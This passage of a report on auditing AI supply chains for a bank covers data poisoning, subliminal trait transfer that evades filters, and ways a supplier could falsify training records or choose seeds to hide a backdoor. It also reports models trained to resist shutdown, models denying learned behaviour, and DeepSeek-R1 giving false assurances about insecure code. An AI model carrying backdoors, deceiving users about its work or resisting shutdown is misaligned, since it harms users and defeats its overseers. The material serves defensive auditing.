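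Training data can carry a trait even when the student model trained on it doesn't show that trait. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) changed how they trained the student, and traits appeared in models that had previously shown almost no sign of them. A dataset that seems safe with one training method could therefore pass on a trait with another.

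Hu and colleagues also developed a way to find such traits. If a hidden instruction shaped the data, that instruction should predict the data better than any other. Their method searches for the instruction under which the original model would be most likely to write the data, then has the model put it into words. In 20 runs on number lists from teacher models with a preference for one of four animals, 18 of the recovered instructions named the right animal. On random samples of data recording which of two answers people preferred, the method almost always returned a generic instruction, which suggests few false alarms. Banerjee and Aarne had written that they knew of no technique for detecting subliminal learning. At least one now exists, although Hu and colleagues tested it only on hidden effects that researchers had deliberately built into datasets.

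In the original experiments, a trait usually passed from teacher to student only if both came from the same base model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction by training students on short answers to ordinary requests instead of numbers. The researchers instructed the teacher to favour a particular person, country or religion, then deleted every answer that visibly did so. Students from other model families still acquired the preference.

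The researchers then tried 11 defences on the data, and none worked consistently. The main filters caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the filter was an AI model that had been told exactly how the attack worked and whom it favoured. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on data from a teacher model that favoured the United Kingdom. GPT-4.1 then named the UK as its favourite in 56% of answers when that AI filter had screened the data, 44% when another model had reworded every answer, and 50% when the researchers had simply removed a tenth of the examples at random.

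Unlike the gibberish backdoor, this attack depended on the percentage of poisoned data. In one comparison, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 were as effective as 4,000 out of 10,000. Most of the experiments used only poisoned data. The attack is therefore less of a worry for web text than for a dataset that a vendor buys from one supplier or generates with one model. Draganov and colleagues thought the examples looked benign, but did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern.

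Human reviewers did badly in a related test. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. The search found 6,575 of them, covering eight behaviours such as resisting shutdown. On 64 datasets that varied in how surprising their effects were, machine-learning researchers predicted the effect correctly in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading AI model was correct in 86%, so an auditor should probably have an AI model read the data too. Both the researchers and the model chose from a short list of effects, and the test doesn't show how well either would do without one.

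Such effects also occur by accident. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. They selected for surprising effects in their search, so the size of their collection does not indicate how common the problem is in ordinary training data.

An auditor who has read every example in the vendor's dataset therefore knows what the vendor set out to teach, but may not know everything the model learned. The source of the examples also matters. A vendor with few real examples of fraud might have a language model invent more, and a table of invented amounts and dates is fairly similar to a list of numbers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each artificial example. The auditor could also fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the same data and test the result. This would measure the effect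 of the data directly, but the auditor would again have to know what to test for.

### What the vendor cannot document

A vendor could keep every payment record, note the origin of each, sign the finished weights and give everything to an auditor, and still know very little about its base model. If each of its million payment records is 100 tokens long, the records total 100 million tokens. The base model might have trained on 11 trillion, so the vendor would have documented only about 0.001% of the text used to train the product.

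The vendor can list the base model as an ingredient and give its hash, but this only identifies the file. The upstream developer would have to disclose what went into the model, and a developer can publish weights without publishing the training data. According to Grác and Ukrop, many steps in making a model go unrecorded or leave records that nobody can verify. The gap in the records may extend to earlier models, because developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successors in this way.

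The bank's contract can require the vendor to keep records, but the vendor may have only a licence from the upstream developer. The bank could choose a base model whose developer publishes its data, but it would still need evidence that the developer had trained the model only on that data.

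## Re-running or proving a training run

A supplier that wants to prove how it trained a model has to show that the data and code it declares produced the weights it delivers. It can begin with a commitment, a short value calculated from a file, much like a hash. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) explains that a good commitment reveals nothing about the file and stops its owner from substituting another file later. Commitments fix what the supplier is claiming. To test the claim, an auditor can repeat all or part of the training, rely on hardware that recorded it, or check a mathematical proof of it.

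| Method | What the supplier records | What the auditor checks | What the auditor must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Data, code, settings and random seeds | Whether a second run ends in the same weights | The software that both runs share |
| Repeating random steps | The same, plus copies of the model saved during training | Whether the chosen steps lead from one saved copy to the next | That the sample would include any falsified steps |
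| Attested hardware | Hashes of what went in and came out, signed by the chips | The signatures and the hashes | The chip makers, and whoever can physically reach the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Commitments to the data and weights, and a proof | The proof | The cryptography and the software that implements it |

### Why a second run gives different weights

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then adds that to 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

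Training involves a vast number of long sums. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI training, splits each sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and different GPUs split it differently, which can change the result slightly. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes of different results. For example, some chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, and the same random seed produces different random numbers on different makers' chips. Most training software has a deterministic mode, but it guarantees identical results only on the same machine. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences carry forward.

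An auditor who repeats an honest training run on different hardware will usually get a different hash. British evaluators had a similar problem with ordinary software when they struggled to match the source code Huawei showed them to the software it delivered.

The auditor can allow for small differences, but a dishonest supplier can then hide small changes within the allowance. Removing the differences is safer. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn wrote a software library that makes every chip add, round and draw random numbers the same way. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) leave the developer's hardware unchanged and have the auditor imitate it. They worked out how three generations of NVIDIA GPUs round and order their sums, and reproduced the GPUs' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Matrix multiplication makes up most, but not all, of the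 arithmetic in training.

### Repeating the whole run

Gensyn used its library to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. It published the data, the code, a copy of the model from every hundredth step, and hashes for each of the 80,957 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, and the result should match to the last bit. If Gensyn had added an undeclared document to a step, repeating that step with the published data would almost certainly produce different hashes from the published ones.

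Training this way took about five times as long as training with standard software. Gensyn used 48 GPUs for 27.8 days and trained Open-1B on only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. It attributes the smaller amount of text to the slowdown and limited resources. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

Checking the whole run would also take a lot of computing time. In Gensyn's tests, one machine with eight GPUs processed 40,000 tokens a second, so it would need about 116 days to repeat the training. Gensyn instead wants many volunteers to certify individual steps. Anyone who relies on their results has to trust the volunteers and confirm that together they covered every step. The volunteers could also all miss a flaw in Gensyn's library, because it would affect both the original run and every repetition.

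Full retraining is much more practical for the bank's vendor. Its million payment records came to about 100 million tokens, and the same machine could train a model of Open-1B's size on them in 42 minutes. A larger model would take longer, but probably not prohibitively long. The vendor would have to use reproducible software from the start and give the auditor the payment records.

### Repeating a random sample of steps

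For longer runs, the supplier can save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at various points in training. The auditor loads one, trains it on the data the supplier says came next, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed that the verifier choose which training steps to repeat. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) developed the approach, mainly to settle who had trained a stolen model and to check work a developer had outsourced. In those cases, the cheater usually wants to avoid the cost of training. A supplier planting a backdoor may be willing to pay for a full training run and falsify only a small part of the record.

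The allowance for rounding differences soon proved to be a weakness, because a forger can work within it. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains that the verifier sets the allowance above the error normally seen when a run is repeated, but far below the difference between two independent runs. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes replacing some training examples with others while keeping the recorded weight changes almost identical.

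In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which checks for undeclared training data by examining how the weights changed during training and how well the model predicts particular examples. It also uses the model's memorization of its training data to detect whether the supplier left declared data out of the training run. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method fails to detect backdoor attacks.

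Proof-of-Training-Steps lets an auditor check training while it is still under way. After each step, the trainer hands over the new weights and the recipe, including the batch of data used. The auditor repeats the step from the same starting weights but updates only the model's last layers, which can take a third of the time. If the distance between the trainer's and the auditor's versions of those layers is larger than repeated honest runs would produce, the trainer probably did not follow the recipe.

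Seddik and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The backdoors made the models refuse legitimate requests or obey harmful ones. The trainer declared clean data but poisoned part of the batch. With 10% of the batch poisoned, three of the four models ended up noticeably further from the auditor's version than an honestly trained model would have. The fourth, Llama 3.2 1B, showed this only at 50%, unless the auditor repeated a few more layers. Concealed extra training steps were easier to detect, and three extra steps more than tripled the distance.

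These results are ratios of distances, and Seddik and colleagues give no detection or false alarm rates, so the bank could not tell how often the method would flag an honest vendor. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the trainer, and the method is poorly suited to LoRA because LoRA trains only added weights and leaves the layers that the auditor compares unchanged. The experiments also used heavy poisoning, whereas an insider who spread 250 poisoned payments evenly through the vendor's million would poison only 0.025% of each batch.

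### How large a sample the auditor needs

Suppose the auditor checks a random 1% of steps, and any falsified step fails the check. Each falsified step has a 99% chance of staying out of the sample. If there are f of them, the chance that the auditor misses them all is about

0.99ᶠ

| Falsified steps | Chance that a 1% sample misses them all | Share of steps to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
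|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 26% |
| 100 | 37% | 3% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Sampling works well against a supplier who falsifies much of a run, but falsifying a small part may be enough to plant a backdoor. For most of Open-1B's training, each step used 4.7 million tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents total 420,000 tokens, so they would all fit into one step. It is uncertain whether a model would retain a backdoor if the poisoned documents appeared in only one of 80,957 steps. If the attacker instead put one document in each of 250 steps, a 1% sample of steps would include at least one of them 92% of the time, so an attacker has good reason to use as few steps as possible.

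Storage limits make falsified steps harder to catch. A copy of Open-1B takes up about 16 gigabytes, including the running averages needed to resume training. Saving a copy after every step would require about 1.3 petabytes, while saving one every hundred steps requires about 13 terabytes. With the smaller archive, an auditor would naturally check blocks of a hundred steps. But if the supplier falsified 100 consecutive steps within one block, a 1% sample of blocks would miss them 99% of the time, compared with 37% for a 1% sample of individual steps.

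*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested block sampling on small networks with at most about 500,000 weights. The auditor repeated ten blocks of 50 steps from each run. It rejected every run in which the trainer had tampered with all the steps. When the trainer had invented the last 10% of a run, the auditor accepted between 31% and 47% of runs, while the formula predicts at most 35%. When the trainer had invented 30%, the auditor accepted between 2% and 4%. A single falsified block, which might be enough to plant a backdoor, would have had a 1.5% to 12% chance of being sampled.

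Nguyen and colleagues also point out two ways to cheat that don't depend on sample size. A supplier that learns which blocks the auditor will check can falsify the others, so the auditor must keep the choice secret until the supplier has committed to the whole run. The supplier could also show checkpoints from an honest run and deliver a different model. To prevent this, the auditor has to confirm that each block starts where the previous one ended and that the last block ends with the delivered weights.

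Repeating the ten blocks took less than 1.5 seconds, but the verifier also trained a reference model to learn what honest training looks like and how much error to allow. This brought the total work to between 1.5 and 2.3 times that of retraining. For one type of image model, the allowance was sometimes very large. The repeated block could differ from the original by as much as 84% of the distance the weights had moved, because the GPU did not reproduce its own results exactly. Bit-for-bit reproducibility would remove the need for any allowance.

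### Training inside attested hardware

Some chips can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or change. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what program it loaded. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends these methods to training, using an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU.

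1. The processor hashes the software in the sealed area, and the GPU signs a report of its own configuration.
2. The software hashes the training data, the settings and the model's design.
3. It trains the model and hashes the finished weights.
4. The processor signs a statement that contains all these hashes.

A large dataset has to stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could alter it during training. The software therefore hashes each record with its position as it reads the data, so replacing or reordering records changes the final hash.

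The bank could compare the signed hash of the weights with the file it received, without seeing the vendor's data. It would learn that a particular program turned a particular dataset into this model. Somebody would still have to read the program and the data to find out whether either was malicious.

Chantasantitam and colleagues trained a model with 124 million weights from scratch and fine-tuned others with up to 8 billion. Their record-keeping added less than 11% to the time for common operations, on top of the slowdown from running in the sealed area. That slowdown is also modest. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models with 41 billion and about 43 billion weights on eight GPUs in one machine. In protected mode, training ran 10% to 13% slower in a standard 16-bit number format and 24% slower in an 8-bit one.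 Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. They measured only speed, not whether the protection holds or how long attestation takes.

Their test ran protected mode across several GPUs at once, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had described two months earlier as not yet possible. The next obstacle is connecting several machines. Protected mode blocks the direct link that GPUs in different machines normally use, so data has to take a slower route through the CPUs. This matters a great deal for the largest models, which train on hundreds or thousands of GPUs.

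The auditor has to trust that Intel and NVIDIA designed their chips properly and kept the signing keys safe. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the connections to memory or swapping the GPU. If the bank's vendor owns the machine, it could easily try these. The vendor could instead rent a machine from a cloud company, but the bank would then have to trust that company to keep attackers away from the hardware.

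*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a compromise for GPUs that have no protected mode. A sealed processor holds the model and the random numbers, sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU, and repeats a random sample of them to check the results. As with any sampled record, a small enough falsification of the GPU's work may escape the check.

### Proving the computation without revealing it

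Suppliers have commercial reasons to keep their data and methods private. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) warns that these reasons may make developers reluctant to reveal their training records, including the weights. A zero-knowledge proof would let them keep all of this secret, because it shows a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The supplier proves that certain training steps, run on the committed data, turned the starting weights into the finished ones. To do this, it rewrites the computation as a huge set of equations and produces a proof that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. The auditor can check the proof in seconds or less. If the cryptography is sound, a supplier that skipped a step or used other data has a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

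Producing the proof is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system that proves LoRA fine-tuning steps for models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights. Each step takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the bank's vendor needed 10,000 steps, proving them all on one GPU would take two weeks to a month. That might be acceptable for a model that a bank will use for years.

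Training all of a model's weights is much harder to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds to prove one training step of a network with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, proving as many steps as Open-1B took would require more than two years even for this small network, and Open-1B is about 160 times larger. Both sets of figures are for single steps, so they do not show that anyone has proved a complete training run for a model of useful size.

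The provers that Xia and colleagues measured also convert the model to whole numbers or a similar fixed format, because the arithmetic GPUs normally use cannot easily be expressed in the equations. The proof applies to training in that format, so a supplier that trained in the ordinary way could not simply attach such a proof to its existing weights.

A bank could easily misunderstand some of these proofs. Liang and colleagues call their system a proof of training, but it proves only how the finished model scores on a test. The vendor commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test material, and the vendor proves the score. The system handles models with up to 13 billion weights. The bank could use it to test a model that the vendor hosts, without seeing the weights, and be sure that the vendor had not swapped in a better model for the test. The result would have the usual limits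 of a behavioural test and would give no information about the training data.

### Who chooses the random numbers

Training uses random numbers for steps such as setting the starting weights and shuffling the data. The software calculates these numbers from a seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can reproduce them. But a supplier that chooses its own seed can manipulate the result without breaking any rule the auditor checks.

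Suppose that one honest training run in a thousand would, by chance, leave the fraud model lenient towards a particular firm. A vendor that secretly trained the model with 1,000 different seeds would have a 63% chance of finding at least one such model. It could then declare that model's seed, and every repetition of the run would reproduce the model. Fine-tuning is fairly cheap, so a vendor could plausibly do this.

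A supplier could also pass off specially prepared starting weights as random. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* raises the possibility of a developer starting with weights already trained on a private dataset. The auditor can rule this out by calculating the starting weights from the seed, provided the supplier did not choose the seed. The undetectable backdoors that cryptographers have constructed also rely on the trainer controlling the random numbers.

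The supplier should therefore commit to its data, code and settings before anyone knows the seed. The auditor and the supplier could then each commit to a secret number, reveal both numbers, and combine them into a seed that neither could have chosen alone. They could instead take the seed from a public value that did not exist when the supplier made its commitment. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using one such value, the hash of the next block in a blockchain, to choose which training steps to check.

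The supplier must also register each attempt before it starts. Otherwise it could discard runs until it got a result it liked, which would amount to choosing the seed. In Nguyen and colleagues' design, a public ledger keeps every registered attempt, including those that failed.

Open-1B's seed was 42, a number that programmers often use as a default. Gensyn's software calculates each random number from the seed and a position, so choosing the seed fixed all of the random numbers. Nothing suggests that Gensyn searched for a favourable seed, but its records could not prove that it didn't.

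### Poison in the declared data

Even a perfect proof shows only that the supplier followed the process it declared. It rules out undeclared data, extra training steps and later edits to the weights. If the declared data contains poisoned examples that plant a backdoor, re-running the training will reproduce that backdoor exactly, and every hash will match.

Open-1B is a good example because its records are so complete. Gensyn drew on four public collections with about 332 million documents in total, mostly web pages, and relied mainly on the filters the collections' makers had already applied. A stranger could have planted 250 documents on the web before those makers gathered their pages. Donaghy and colleagues claim that auditors can now detect backdoors that come from undisclosed data, but acknowledge that their method does not remove biases from the data they disclosed.

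The declared code could also contain a harmful instruction that nobody noticed, so even with a proof, the auditor would have to examine the code and the data.

If someone later found a trigger, investigators could use a verified record to search the exact data the model learned from, remove the suspicious examples and retrain the model with the same seed. If the backdoor disappeared, they would have strong evidence that those examples had caused it. Without a verified record, the vendor might hand over a cleaned version of the data, and the investigators would have no way to tell.

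The bank's vendor could probably provide such a record for its own fine-tuning, but not for the base model. Open-1B comes with a record of its pre-training, but Llama 3.3 70B, the base model for AuditBench, has more than 40 times as many weights.

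## Evidence of intent

With a verified training record, investigators could trace a harmful behaviour to the examples that taught it, but they would still not know why someone included them. Suppose 250 fraudulent payments in the vendor's data contain the same odd phrase and the label "legitimate". An engineer may have added them to steal money, or may have added them to test the company's defences and forgotten to remove them. The same data, code and seed produce the same weights whatever the motive, so investigators cannot determine the motive by examining the model.

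The model's weights can help establish what someone did. Investigators then have to infer that person's state of mind from those acts and the circumstances, as courts routinely do.

### What the law means by intent

US federal criminal law has no single set of definitions for states of mind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026). Courts sometimes take guidance from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, an influential model statute that defines four states of mind.

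| State of mind | Test, in brief | How it might arise at the bank's vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person consciously aims to do the act or cause the result | An engineer plants a trigger so that a friend's fraudulent payments get through |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain of the result | A manager ships the model despite knowing that thieves have the trigger and will use it |
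| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A manager hears that a data supplier may be compromised and uses its data unchecked |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | Nobody at the vendor considers where the data came from |

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved. The code treats a person as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe it does not. A vendor that avoids scanning its base model because it thinks the model very probably contains a backdoor could therefore count as knowing about the backdoor.

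In everyday speech, "malicious intent" is closest in meaning to purpose. To prove fraud, prosecutors must show something similar. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen lists an intent to defraud among the elements of wire fraud. To prove that a company imported goods using a false statement, prosecutors must show that it knew the statement was false.

A regulator that only wants to keep a product off the market may not need to prove any state of mind. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refuses to certify cars with a "defeat device". A component counts as one if it makes the emission controls less effective in normal driving without an accepted justification, such as protecting the engine, regardless of the engineer's motive. The offender's state of mind is also irrelevant in "strict liability" crimes, for which the Congressional Research Service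 gives explosives and toxic substances as typical subjects.

The bank can write its contract the same way. It could reserve the right to reject a model that approves obvious fraud when a certain phrase is present, or a vendor that cannot show who changed its training data. In either case, the bank would not have to accuse anyone of malice.

### From a model's behaviour to a person's purpose

Evidence supports malice only if it is more likely under malice than under the innocent explanations. In terms of odds,

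odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if malicious ÷ probability if innocent)

A behaviour looks suspicious when it appears only in narrow circumstances, it benefits an identifiable party, and the model outputs a denial when asked about it. Each of these features can have an innocent explanation.

Models can learn narrow behaviour by accident. If every large payment to one firm in the vendor's records was legitimate, the model may learn to trust large payments to that firm. The auditor can check the records for such a pattern. An outsider could also have planted the behaviour by poisoning data that the vendor collected in good faith.

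Almost any bias benefits somebody, so a bias is stronger evidence of malice if the bank suspected the firm it favours before testing. Suppose honest training leaves the model too lenient towards one firm in a thousand. If the bank tests 10,000 firms, it should expect to find about ten favoured firms even if everyone is honest, so finding one is almost no evidence of malice. But suppose the bank already suspected one firm because its owner is related to an engineer at the vendor. If a malicious engineer would have produced the leniency 90% of the time, finding it multiplies the odds of malice by 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900. This would raise a 0.1% probability of malice to about 47%.

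A model's denial is weak evidence because models often cannot describe what they have learned, as the Llama copy of Anthropic's score-seeking model showed. A denial would matter more if the auditor found training examples that taught the model to deny the behaviour, since somebody must have produced or selected them. Even then, the examples might be part of an authorised test.

Evidence about people can address their knowledge and motives more directly, but it also needs checking against innocent explanations.

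| Evidence | What it could show | Innocent explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | What someone knew or wanted | A joke, or the planning of an authorised security test |
| Code and data history | Who made a change, and when | The person imported outside data without knowing it was poisoned |
| Access logs | Which account reached the data or weights | An intruder used stolen credentials |
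| Payments | Who gained, and who paid whom | An ordinary business or family transaction |
| Witnesses | What people said and did | A faulty memory, or an accomplice shifting the blame |

Stolen credentials are a realistic possibility. In a fictional scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, Chinese operatives use several engineers' accounts at an AI company to learn how its data filters work, then poison public code so that it passes them. The company's logs would point to the engineers. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend tamper-proof logs, since an insider might otherwise erase the evidence or frame someone else.

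The records are most persuasive together because an innocent explanation has to fit all of them. Stolen credentials could explain why an engineer's account changed the data, but not why the favoured firm then paid the engineer.

### DeepSeek-R1's insecure code

Records of this kind are missing for DeepSeek-R1. The American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike tested the open-weight model and found that it wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of a standing instruction and ran every combination five times. Most versions described who the code was for, which had no bearing on the tasks.

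Another AI model graded the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also graded. R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instruction contained no trigger words, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, about 20 more than expected at the baseline rate. With 121 versions tested, one such gap would not be conclusive, but CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for several, including those that mentioned Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet. These effects cluster around politically sensitive subjects, which makes chance a poor explanation.

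At first sight, this resembles a deliberate backdoor, because the behaviour depends on particular words and could help a government spy on the groups concerned. R1 also gave false assurances about its work. In one case it produced invalid code for a financial institution in Tibet, along with a claim that the code followed "PayPal's best practices".

CrowdStrike nevertheless thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to write insecure code, and said it lacked the information to determine the cause. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have added training to make R1 comply. That training may have taught the model negative associations with certain groups, which affected its code. When training for one narrow purpose makes a model behave badly in unrelated tasks, researchers call the side effect emergent misalignment.

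R1's refusals probably have a different explanation from its insecure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a detailed answer. The researchers ran the weights without any outside filter, so the model must have learned to refuse in training. Someone at DeepSeek could well have wanted R1 to refuse sensitive requests without wanting or expecting it to write insecure code. An investigator would have to establish intent separately for each behaviour.

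The modest size of the effect does not show whether it was intended. Nearly three quarters of the answers for the Tibetan control system were not vulnerable, which would be a poor result for a saboteur who wanted reliable access. But a saboteur who wanted to avoid detection might prefer a small effect.

DeepSeek could test the side-effect explanation by training two copies of the model, one with the political training and one without. If only the politically trained copy wrote worse code for these groups, the political training would be enough to explain the behaviour. This would make deliberate sabotage less likely, though someone at DeepSeek could still have noticed the effect and welcomed it. Checking for that would require messages or witnesses.

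The behaviour can also spread to other models through training data. CrowdStrike found largely the same pattern, often in a more extreme form, in a smaller Llama model trained on R1's answers. Another company could unintentionally give its own model the bias by training it on such answers, much as other harmless-looking data can carry hidden traits. But if the company learned of the finding and then sold a coding tool to a Tibetan organisation without testing for the problem, a regulator might have a case for recklessness, whatever DeepSeek had intended.

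### Volkswagen's emissions software

Investigators had much better evidence of intent against Volkswagen. In its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, the company admitted that between 2009 and 2015 it and its subsidiaries sold about 585,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software designed to cheat emissions tests.

Regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place, using published speed patterns. The software in the 2.0-litre cars recognised these patterns and switched to a mode that met the limit for nitrogen oxides. In normal driving, emissions were sometimes 35 times the limit. Repeating the official test could not reveal the excess emissions, because the software recognised the patterns each time.

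Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road instead. Two of the three vehicles they tested emitted up to about 40 times the limit. After Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, they blamed driving patterns and technical issues. California's regulator asked increasingly detailed questions and ran more tests, and US regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed supervisors and told California officials that some cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer.

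The road tests had exposed the discrepancy but could not prove why it existed. The company's own records and employees supplied that proof:

- In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the software, which Volkswagen had borrowed from Audi, was "pure" cycle-beating and that they could not use it in that form in the US project.
- That November, engineers explained the software's purpose to a supervisor, who approved it and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.
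- In 2012 two supervisors told engineers to destroy a document that illustrated how the software worked.
- In August 2015 supervisors approved a script for concealing the software from California's regulator.
- As the company prepared to confess, about 40 employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which it later recovered.

People who believed that the emissions gap was a technical accident would have had little reason to behave this way.

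The software also revealed more about intent than a model's weights would. In 2013 a supervisor authorised a function that used the steering wheel angle to detect a test, since drivers don't steer on a dynamometer. An investigator who found this in the code could ask why the exhaust treatment depended on steering. A language model that recognises tests has no such line of code, and its developers may not have intended it to have the ability.

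Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. Under US law, the company was responsible for crimes its employees committed within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. Prosecutors would have found it harder to hold the company responsible for an employee who was secretly robbing its customers.

### The rigged lottery machines

Eddie Tipton was that kind of insider. He wrote software for the Multi-State Lottery Association, which supplied state lotteries with computers that drew winning numbers at random. An outside firm was supposed to verify the code before a lottery used it. But according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), one file in Wisconsin's machines differed from the version the association had submitted for verification.

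The altered file produced predictable numbers only when the draw took place after 8 p.m. on one of three days of the year, and that day was a Wednesday or Saturday. A test at a random moment would have met all these conditions about once in 2,555 tries. Even then, the six numbers would have looked ordinary, and the tester would have noticed a problem only by repeating the draw and getting the same six.

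Accounts differ on how Tipton got the file past the auditors. According to an investigator's affidavit, reported in the ABA Journal's *Former lottery security chief and his brother, an ex-judge, charged with rigging*, he installed it after a security firm's audit. Robert Rhodes, a friend who collected one of the jackpots, recalled Tipton saying that he compiled the code on camera while an outside auditor watched online, and slipped in a file with the same size and checksum as the legitimate one. A checksum is a short value used mainly to catch accidental errors, and it can be much easier to forge than a cryptographic hash. In either case, comparing the hash of the file in the machines with a trusted hash of the legitimate file should have exposed the substitution.

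The scheme came to light after Tipton's group tried to claim a $16.5 million Iowa jackpot anonymously. The lottery refused because its rules required the names of the ticket's buyer and owner, according to CBS News' *Mastermind Of Lottery Fraud Admits He Rigged Jackpots*. In October 2014, investigators released a shop's recording of the purchase, and a tip identified Tipton. They then looked for wins elsewhere by people connected to him.

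Wisconsin had retired its machines in 2013 and kept them in locked storage. An analyst used them to recreate the conditions of four suspect draws and got the same numbers the lottery had drawn. The chance of matching even one draw by luck is about one in 14 million. The matches proved that the altered file had determined the results, but not who had written it or why.

Rhodes provided much of that evidence. He told investigators that Tipton had given him cards with sets of numbers to play in the draw on 29 December 2007 and had taken a share of the winnings in cash. Rhodes was a suspect and spoke under an agreement with prosecutors, so he had a reason to blame Tipton. But the ticket and the bank records supported important parts of his account. The ticket was for that draw and had hand-picked numbers, and the lottery had wired $783,257.72 to the Texas account of a company that Rhodes had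 set up.

In June 2017 Tipton admitted in court that he had written code that let him predict winning numbers, and that he had shared the proceeds. He said he had thought he was exploiting a loophole and did not believe it was illegal. Under the American Law Institute's code, that belief would not normally be a defence, because prosecutors generally do not have to prove that offenders knew they were breaking the law.

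Iowa's investigators had less to work with because someone had wiped the older machines there. A jury still convicted Tipton in 2015. The evidence against him included recognition of his voice on the shop's recording, his access to the machines and gaps in the camera footage of them, according to a case summary by Midpage (2017). The Iowa Supreme Court threw out the conviction days before his guilty plea. It dismissed the tampering charge because the state had missed a three-year deadline and had not investigated diligently enough to qualify for an extension (Laird, 2017, *Supreme Court's lottery ruling a lesson for Iowa law enforcement*).

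A backdoor could also remain unused for years, so the bank should keep an exact copy of every model version it uses, along with the scores each one produced. If the vendor hosts the model, the contract would have to require the vendor to keep the copies. Investigators in Wisconsin were able to reproduce a suspicious result, but without these records the bank's investigators might not be able to.

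### When an investigation finds nothing

No single record can prove that a vendor had no malicious intent, although one authentic email can prove that it did. A vendor with no incriminating messages may be honest, or a malicious employee may have used a private phone. Volkswagen's emissions cheating stayed secret for years even though many employees knew about it. An insider working alone would depend on fewer people staying silent.

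Suppose that 1% of vendors employ someone who has corrupted a model, and that a thorough investigation finds proof in 70% of those cases and never wrongly accuses anyone. These numbers are invented, and the 70% is generous. Proof would settle the question. If the investigation finds nothing, the risk that the vendor employs such a person falls from 1% to about 0.3%. A second investigation of the same records would cut the risk by a smaller proportion, because it would also miss offenders who left no trace in those records. To reduce the risk much further, investigators would need a new source of evidence, such as bank records or a former employee.

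Investigators would also need access to the other companies in the supply chain. If half of the original 1% risk came from the upstream developer, even a perfect investigation that cleared the vendor would leave a risk of about 0.5%.

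## Banking supervision

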